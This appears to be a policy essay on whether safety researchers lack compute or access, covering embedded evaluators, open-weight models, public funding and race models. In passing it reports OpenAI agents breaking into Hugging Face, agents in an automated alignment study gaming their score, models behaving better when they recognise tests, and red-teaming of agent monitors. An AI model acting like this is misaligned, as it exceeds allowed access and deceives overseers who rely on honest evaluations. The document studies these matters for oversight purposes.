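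Khandelwal and colleagues present this as good news, and it partly is, since the run would cost about $2,600 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. But a safety experiment usually compares several models, such as one trained on clean data and others trained on different amounts of poisoned data. Training five versions would occupy the same four GPUs for 90 days, and redoing the experiment after a design mistake would take another 90. The models would still be tiny, and some behaviours may not appear at that size.

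All three studies cover machine learning as a whole. Safety researchers may well be less limited by compute than the average academic, since many of them work on existing models, but they may also need larger models. The studies are good evidence that compute limits who can train models, but much weaker evidence that it limits who can test them.

### Evidence that access is short

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the most thorough argument that access matters. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot rule out failures and has trouble telling whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. With the parameters, an auditor can use the model's own calculations to search for inputs that break it, which is much more efficient than guessing. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code and training data.

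*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum for an audit because they work on any kind of system and carry less risk for the company than stronger forms of access. It also argues that their results reflect how the system will behave in use, since the auditor sends the same kind of input that a user would. This is a fair point about products, but it is less reassuring if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

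In 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became the non-profit METR, test GPT-4 before release. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC concluded that reliably judging the model's risky abilities would require access to the final version and the chance to fine-tune it. ARC had not tested the final version or fine-tuned the model. METR staff have since said that they are limited more by companies' willingness to share access and information than by their own capacity or expertise.

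Researchers who use the ordinary customer interface face a legal problem as well. A company's terms of service often forbid what a tester needs to try, such as getting a model to explain how to make a weapon. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the threat of a suspended account or a lawsuit discourages good-faith research. They asked companies to promise not to sue such researchers or close their accounts. An independent body, such as a university, could decide who counts as a good-faith researcher, so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics. Companies could make this promise without providing any compute, and public compute wouldn't remove the need for it.

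Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager (2023) worked out what access researchers need to study closed models, and proposed a "research API", a more open version of the interface that customers use. Researchers could sample from the model in more detail, fine-tune it, and inspect or change its internal activity, without getting a copy of its weights. Companies have adopted only the easiest parts of this approach, which is called structured access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits for its ordinary interface, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for safety researchers. OpenAI's maximum would have paid for 2.5% of the runs in Kapoor's agent study. The credits also only buy more black-box access, which most academics could already afford in small amounts.

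### What evaluators get inside the companies

Selected organisations get more access to models than academics do. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors, including METR and the British and American government institutes, early versions and release candidates of its o3 model. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it gets what each company agrees to. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

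Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model can miss a lot. Companies use their models internally long before release, so some of the worst accidents could happen before any outsider sees the model. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came from a model still in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it.

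In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic has come closest to keeping that promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

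Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. Those in the lowest of its three tiers do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already sells services, as its first embedded evaluator, and it pays for the work. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

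OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. The table shows the terms. Those for Anthropic come from Reuters, and those for OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it can see | Main limits |
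|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | No customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Code, datasets, training results and intermediate versions of models, for four months | OpenAI picks the staff it may talk to |
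| Transluce | OpenAI | A few models with raw reasoning, and selected safety tests, for six weeks | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR | OpenAI | Versions and records from one large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointing out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, and that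 it expects to deepen these relationships. The blogger's strongest criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### Whether better access changed the findings

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far, although most of it predates the embedded arrangement. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but did not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

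Access to unreleased models made a modest difference. Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's margin of error was 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are statistically hard to tell apart.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low. But after seeing the private version of the report and much other internal data, METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report could have suspected this, but would have had little evidence for it.

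Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The first reason is about profit and the second is a genuine safety concern, but the public can't tell how much each contributed to the decision.

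Compute hardly came up in any of this. METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. It takes no payment from the companies and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI is paying for the compute in Transluce's pilot. Compute costs the companies very little to provide, but an evaluator that relies on them for it loses the compute if it loses access to their models.

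The evaluators were short of time and people, and longer visits would have helped them more than additional chips. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

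Short visits can still be useful. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI. They also found weaknesses that outsiders couldn't have looked for, because the monitoring systems aren't public.

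### How far open-weight models help

Anyone can study an open-weight model without asking the company that made it. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, but evaluated closed models in partnership with their developers. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a researcher studying how refusals work in general, or whether a new monitoring technique catches a deceptive model, can probably use an open-weight model and expect the findings to apply to closed ones.

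Some questions are about a particular company's system, though, and for those an open-weight model is no substitute:

- Whether a product that millions of people use is safe, including the filters around the model, which the company can change at any time.
- What happened during an incident, such as the one at Hugging Face, where the evidence is in the company's own records.
- Whether the company's monitoring and internal rules would catch a model that misbehaved.
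- What the newest models can do in the months before an open-weight model catches up.

Finding out when a model started to deceive users also requires checkpoints saved during its training. Fully open models such as Apertus and OLMo come with these checkpoints, but the models are weaker.

Researchers can download large open-weight models, but running them takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that METR tested, has 671 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a machine with eight H100s, so a laboratory would need two such machines to run the model. Keeping both for a year would take about 140,000 GPU-hours, including time when nobody was using the model, and would cost $210,000 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. Many universities can't pay for that, so their researchers study smaller models.

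### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers could cut the cost by sharing one copy of the model. The National Science Foundation gave a team led by David Bau at Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large open-weight models and lets researchers look inside them over the internet. The grant is about what the GPU-hours for Apertus 70B would have cost at the same $1.50 rate, although it also has to cover staff and software.

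A commercial host accepts a question and returns an answer. NDIF also accepts instructions about what to do in the middle of the calculation:

1. The researcher writes a short program with a free software library, NNsight. The program marks points inside the model and describes what to read or change there, for example "save the activity at layer 30" or "remove this pattern and continue".
2. The library doesn't run these steps on the researcher's computer. It records them and sends them to NDIF with the input text.
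3. NDIF's server runs the model on the text, carries out each step at the marked point, and returns only the results that the researcher asked for.

Many people can therefore run different experiments on the same copy of the model without owning the chips. Arditi's test for the refusal pattern needs this kind of access. A doctoral student with a laptop could run it remotely on a model too large for any machine in the department.

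The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) supports safety research that cheap commercial hosting doesn't, because commercial hosts have little reason to let customers alter a model while it is answering. It doesn't reduce dependence on AI companies much, since it runs the models they choose to release. It's also a poor fit for heavy retraining, because each user needs a separate copy of the parameters, which removes most of the savings from sharing.

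In principle, a company could use the same design for a closed model. Researchers would get the internal activity they asked for but not the model file, an arrangement close to the research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed. Companies have some reason to hesitate. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the ordinary customer interface. An interface that returned internal activity would reveal much more.

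Strict limits on volume and a list of approved users would reduce the risk, and a company that lets six outsiders work on its own computers has already accepted a similar risk. The objection seems weaker to me for year-old models, because competitors would gain little from copying them. Researchers would still find those models useful, especially if the company published the same kinds of test results for its newer ones.

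### When agents do the research

If AI agents can do safety research, a government could buy more of it by buying chips. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) tested whether they can. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The score measured how much of the strong model's potential a method recovered.

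Human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a common forum, recovered 97% after about 800 hours of combined work. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

The result has several limitations. Some agents scored well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and skipped the weak teacher. Anthropic saw no significant improvement when it applied the best method in training one of its production models. It also picked a problem that suits agents, because a program can score every attempt in minutes, which isn't possible for questions such as whether a company handled an incident honestly.

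The METR team's reading of transcripts at OpenAI falls somewhere in between. Agents can go through far more transcripts than three people can, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on the investigation, complained that their output often missed key details or was overconfident. This meant that someone had to check it. Anthropic staff told METR that the company's researchers still mainly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that more independent contributions were coming.

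Public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI can't run Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its parameters. A university that wants Claude to do its research has to pay Anthropic for access, and its safety work then depends on a company whose products it may be studying. Public compute can instead run open-weight agents, which the university can inspect. These are some months behind, but that may not matter for routine experiments. If agents keep improving, safety researchers will be able to use far more compute than they do now, so their modest demand today would be a poor guide to how much a public programme should buy.

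Agents would also make access more valuable. Today, an evaluator couldn't read a million internal transcripts, so a company gives up little by sharing a sample. Once agents can read them reliably, evaluators could use them to check whether a worrying incident was a one-off. Companies would then have more to lose by opening their records, and evaluators would have more reason to insist on access.

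### What each kind of research lacks

Researchers who test models through the customer interface don't need more chips, and they usually have the basic access they need. They lack protection from account suspensions and lawsuits, so a law or a company's written promise would help them more than any grant. The exception is large tests of agents, where a $40,000 bill is more than many university groups can afford. Cash or credits would solve that problem, but GPU-hours would help only with open-weight models.

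The main obstacle to research on model internals varies by model. On open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters, a university group can do most of what it wants with a few GPUs, and skilled people are probably scarcer than chips. On the largest open-weight models, the obstacle is compute, and a shared service such as NDIF costs much less than giving every group its own machines. On closed models, researchers need access to the internals that only the company can give.

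Retraining follows almost the same pattern, but the remedy is worse, because the fine-tuning services that companies sell let researchers change a model without seeing what changed inside it. Companies can also withdraw these services or filter the examples that customers submit. To test whether a closed model's safeguards survive determined retraining, an evaluator needs an agreement with its developer.

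A lack of compute clearly limits safety research that involves training models from scratch. Researchers need no company's permission for this work, they can build on the data and code of fully open models, and a single grant can cover dozens of models. It is also hard to study how deception or a hidden weakness develops during training any other way. If a public compute programme could reserve hours for only one kind of safety research, this would be the best choice.

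Researchers can use public compute and open-weight agents to build and test ways of monitoring long agent runs, and automated research should make this cheaper. Finding out whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents have misbehaved requires the companies' records, staff who are allowed to talk freely, and months rather than days to review the material. Public compute can speed up that review but can't get evaluators the access they need for it.

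## How much public compute and money goes to safety research

Public compute would help safety researchers most if they could use it to train their own models from scratch, but most governments do nothing to ensure that any of it reaches them. The amount that does depends partly on how safety research is defined. The figures below include money and compute that support work on how AI systems fail or how to control them. They exclude laboratories that use AI to detect new viruses, even though ministers may call that work AI security.

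### What the compute programmes ask for

The British government names priority subjects when it offers time on its AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered awards of 200,000 and one million GPU-hours for materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven discovery. Its *AI open access call* (2026) covered the same six subjects and offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Safety was not a priority subject in either call.

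A safety researcher could still have applied under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms and software tools. But reviewers scored proposals partly on how well they matched the priority subjects, so a team studying deceptive models would have had to present its work as a tool for discovery. Applicants also had to explain how they would handle ethical issues in their own projects, which a fusion team could do well without studying AI safety.

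*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) cites an official evaluation that found 414 projects from 43 universities on AIRR. Salmon does not break the projects down by subject. Sorting them by title into safety and other research would be unreliable, because a project on "robust" medical imaging could reasonably count as either.

Start-ups are also competing for public compute. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the state's venture fund received over 200 applications in three months. Applicants asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours, about 17 months of Isambard-AI's full capacity. The fund mentions frontier models, drug discovery and cybersecurity tools among the founders' projects, but not safety research.

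American lawmakers have at least made safety part of NAIRR's purpose. According to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, two of the programme's four goals would be to advance safe, reliable and trustworthy AI and to support the testing of AI systems. Neither goal has a set share of the compute, and the share that the House bill originally set aside for safety also covered privacy and ethics.

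Even a modest share of public compute would matter for safety research. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the pilot's initial resources equalled about 5,000 H100 GPUs. A tenth of that for a year would be 4.4 million GPU-hours, enough to train more than 240 models of the kind Kyle O'Brien's team used to study filtering dangerous material out of training data. The actual number would be lower, because most of the machines are available to the pilot for only part of the year.

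The European programmes serve start-ups, industry and science, and EFAI's founders haven't announced a safety programme.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain spends its safety money mainly on the AI Security Institute, a government body that employs more than 100 technical staff. The institute tests leading models before their release, and it measures how much models help with cyberattacks and how well companies' safeguards work. It also studies alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and control (supervising systems safely even if alignment fails). By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

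In October 2025, DSIT (2025), then Britain's science ministry, gave the institute's budget as £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years. It described the lower figure as enough to maintain current operations, although it was a 9% cut before inflation. After the incidents of summer 2026 changed the politics, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute that October, but did not give the period it covers. If ministers spread the money over the three years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year.

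The institute also has better access to public compute than any university. The government's compute roadmap guarantees it dedicated capacity, though not a specific number of GPU-hours, and it has priority on more than £1.5 billion of existing and planned machines. Officials can pause other AIRR users for urgent national needs, so the institute could probably get a large allocation quickly. Nvidia has given the institute more capacity for testing AI agents, according to trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*.

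More money hasn't given the institute a right to test private models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had let nobody outside the United States use Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

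### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside researchers. Its largest scheme, described in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Researchers could also get cloud computing, venture capital and advice from the institute's alignment team. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits was available, enough for more than 4 million GPU-hours at $1.50 each.

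This money is only partly public. The project has 16 backers, including the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, several philanthropies, and four companies that sell AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In that announcement, from February 2026, the government promised a second round that summer. A similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, according to the project's website, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

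Under an earlier, broader scheme, *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the AI Security Institute announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, to protect services such as hospitals and financial markets from AI-related risks. Some of the projects are closer to infrastructure security than to research on how models behave.

### Safeguarded AI and the institutes abroad

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. It aims to provide mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a particular setting, such as balancing an electricity grid. Engineers first write a model of the grid and a precise list of what must never happen. An AI system then proposes a way to run the grid, together with a proof that the plan stays within those limits. A much simpler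 program checks the proof and rejects any plan that fails.

People would therefore have to trust only the checker and the model of the grid, not the AI that produced the plan. The weak point is the model of the grid, because a valid proof doesn't protect against a failure that the engineers left out of it. Nobody knows how to write down the equivalent limits for a general-purpose chatbot. Companies that sell chatbots have little reason to pay for this kind of research, so it is a good candidate for public money.

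Other countries spend less. The American testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, though pending legislation from House Republicans would raise it to $100 million. In 2024 Canada gave its safety institute C$50 million over five years, out of a C$2.4 billion AI package that went mostly to compute. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the law on large models, hires contractors for some of its safety testing. Its 2025 tender for that work was worth about €9 million, less than a thousandth of what the Commission says the EU and its members are spending on AI Factories.

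### The share, and what companies spend

| Programme | Total | For safety research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | £2 billion | £240 million | 12% |
| UK autumn AI package, 2026 | Over £700 million | £120 million | About 17% |
| Canadian AI package, 2024 | C$2.4 billion | C$50 million | About 2% |
| AIRR open access call, 2026 | 8 million GPU-hours | None reserved | 0% |
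| EFAI, planned hours per year | 100 million GPU-hours | None announced | 0% so far |

The money in both British rows goes to the AI Security Institute. The 2025 figures come from Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The 2026 share depends heavily on what counts as safety research. *Budget Bytes*, by the British technology trade association techUK, puts £415 million of the package, or almost 60%, under AI security. But £295 million of that pays for biosecurity and for defending computer networks, often with AI tools. The new biosecurity laboratory will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may depend more on the companies than on the state.

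A stricter count could also include the £40 million that Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. This would raise the 2026 share to a little over a fifth.

Philanthropists fund safety research on a similar scale to the British government. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. METR raised $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, not far short of the AI Security Institute's 2025/26 budget of nearly $90 million. The comparison slightly overstates METR's funding, since donors may pay over several years.

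Companies probably spend much more, but none of the leading developers publishes a safety budget that outsiders can check. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent systems. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. Even a small share of a leading company's compute would be large by public standards. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 imply that 1% of those not serving customers would be about 8,500 H100s, more chips than Isambard-AI has.

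### How much of it is additional

Even a generous safety share can achieve little if it pays for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose a government sets up a programme of 100 million GPU-hours a year and reserves 10% for safety, which is 10 million hours. If other funders would have paid for 40% of that work, the programme adds only the remaining 60%:

100 million × 0.10 × (1 − 0.40) = 6 million GPU-hours

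The government would report 10 million hours of safety research and have added 6 million.

The gain can also depend on how other funders use the money they save. Suppose a foundation would otherwise have bought 4 million of the 10 million reserved hours. If it spends half of its savings on compute for other safety projects, the gain rises from 6 million hours to 8 million. If it gives all the money to malaria research, the gain stays at 6 million. The gain is smaller if some projects are about safety only in their titles. If such projects used a quarter of the reserved hours, 7.5 million hours would remain. Assuming other funders would still have bought 40% of those, the gain would be 4.5 million.

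Nobody has measured the 40% for a real programme, and it surely varies by subject. Foundations and companies already pay for many cheap tests of finished models, but few of them will pay to train dozens of models on different data. A GPU-hour reserved for that training is therefore more likely to support research that would not otherwise happen.

One criterion in the 2026 AIRR call was whether the project offered an opportunity "that would not be possible without access to the AIRR", but applicants have an obvious reason to say yes. The official evaluation has a similar weakness. According to Salmon, about two-fifths of AIRR users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, but this doesn't show how many would have managed it on other machines.

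The 2026 call makes a better test possible. Officials rank applications in three tiers and may use a lottery, introduced for another reason, to decide which middle-tier projects get compute. The winners and losers should be alike on average, so officials could follow both groups for two years to see how many losers found compute elsewhere and finished the work anyway. That number is missing from the calculation above. To learn about safety research in particular, they would need enough safety projects in the lottery, which is unlikely under the current priorities.

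### When safety research speeds up AI

Some critics object that safety and capability research overlap, so a grant for one may pay for the other. The best example in their favour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted to teach a program goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second model learned to predict people's choices, and the program then practised until that model rated it highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

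Researchers worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 largely for safety reasons. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to language models, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success set off much of the current AI race. If a public funder had paid for the 2017 research, it could fairly have called the money a safety grant, but the grant would also have helped create one of the most successful commercial products in AI.

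Christiano has replied that simpler methods worked nearly as well, so companies would have made their models useful without his method after a short delay. He is defending his own work, but the argument is plausible, since companies were already tuning models on examples of good answers. He also thinks researchers needed to try the basic method before they could study its failures.

O'Brien's data-filtering experiments, by contrast, produced a model with less knowledge of biological threats. A rival developer probably could not use that result to build a more powerful system. The same is true of studies showing how cheaply someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

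Much of the research falls between these cases. Better monitoring of AI agents helps a company catch misbehaving ones, but it also lets the company run more agents with fewer people watching, and some of those agents will be doing AI research. British ministers treat this as an advantage. At the launch of the Alignment Project, the UK government argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and keep Britain's competitive edge. HM Treasury similarly expects the 2026 security money to speed up adoption by businesses and public services. Adoption brings in the revenue that pays for larger models, although it isn't the same as capability.

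Supporters of such grants can answer that safety methods protect people only if companies use them, and that companies prefer methods that also improve their products and would not use one that made a model safe but useless.

They can also point out that the grants are tiny. The Alignment Project's average award would buy about 400,000 GPU-hours if spent entirely on compute, which OpenAI's fleet could supply in about 15 minutes. If a grant led to a finding that improved products, a company would probably have reached it soon anyway. But this also weakens the case for the grant, because the finding's safety benefits would have arrived soon too. Public money for safety therefore does the most good and the least harm on questions that companies have little commercial reason to answer, such as which kinds of training data make a model dangerous or how long its safeguards survive an attack.

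## What another well-funded developer does to the race

A public laboratory that trains its own models could affect safety far more than a research grant does, because private companies might respond to it as they do to each other. Whether they became more or less careful would depend on why developers cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-known answer by modelling AI development as a race in which precautions slow developers down.

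### Who wins, and how carefully

In one model of the race, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which covers its talent and resources. It also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

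Three numbers describe the setting:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *µ* is the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, talent and money mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- *e* is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

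Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and only the runner-up can threaten it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ, which gives it *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore stay behind as long as

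*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. That level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead Δ is larger than *e*, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *es* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*es*/*µ*. The expected loss is ε/*n*, the extra risk of disaster times the chance of winning. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, the same reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). In both cases *s* is capped at 1.

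Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the total risk of disaster.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or 0 if *µ* ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1, otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*, otherwise the same plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

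When *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the teams are as hostile as the model allows. If two teams know each other's capability, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42%.

| Teams | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts, and their pattern is more useful than the exact values. A fourth team adds between 8 and 17 percentage points of risk, and each further team adds less. Enmity matters more than the number of teams. If enmity fell to 0.5, the risk with four fully informed teams would drop from 61% to 39%, which is lower than the risk with two hostile ones.

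An extra team can occasionally lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 3.1% for three.

### A newcomer with different aims

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all the teams want the same things. A public laboratory might not try to win, might lag too far behind to matter, might be glad if a rival succeeded, or might share its safety methods. The rule for when a runner-up overtakes the leader still works if one team is different, so an example can show the effect of each change.

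Suppose company A has a capability of 1.5 and company B has 1.2, their enmity is 1, and everyone knows these values. A is ahead by 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk is 70%. A public laboratory then joins the race.

| Newcomer | A's safety level | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 70% |
| Races, capability 1.4 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Races, capability 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Always takes every precaution, capability 1.4 | 0.3 | 70% |
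| Has an enmity of only 0.25, capability 1.4 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Takes every precaution and halves the cost of safety for all | 0.6 | 40% |
| Races and halves the cost of safety for all, capability 1.4 | 0.2 | 80% |

The racing laboratory does harm because it is closer to A in capability than B is. If its capability is 0.5, it does not threaten A, and nothing changes.

A laboratory that always takes every precaution has no effect either, because it scores 0.4 against A's 1.2 and A can ignore it. Even with a capability of 1.9, more than either company's, it would score only 0.9, and its caution would protect nobody because A, which is less careful, would still win.

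Goodwill towards rivals doesn't help much if only the laboratory has it. With an enmity of 0.25, the laboratory would overtake A only if A's safety level rose above 0.4, but B already keeps that level at 0.3. The enmity between the companies matters more. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If such promises halved the enmity between A and B, the risk would fall to 40% without a new laboratory.

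Of the possible changes to the laboratory itself, only sharing safety methods makes the race safer than it would be without the laboratory. In the model, each unit of safety reduces a developer's speed by one unit. If the laboratory published methods that halved this loss of speed, A could take twice as many precautions with the same lead. But if the laboratory also raced, the risk would be 80%, higher than before it joined. In the earlier table, adding a racing laboratory to three companies raises the risk from 53% to 61%, and its methods would have to cut the speed lost to safety by about 22% to undo that increase.

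### Models in which rivals can respond

Teams in Armstrong's model choose once, so they can't wait to see what the others do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version gives the best chance of winning and the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states.

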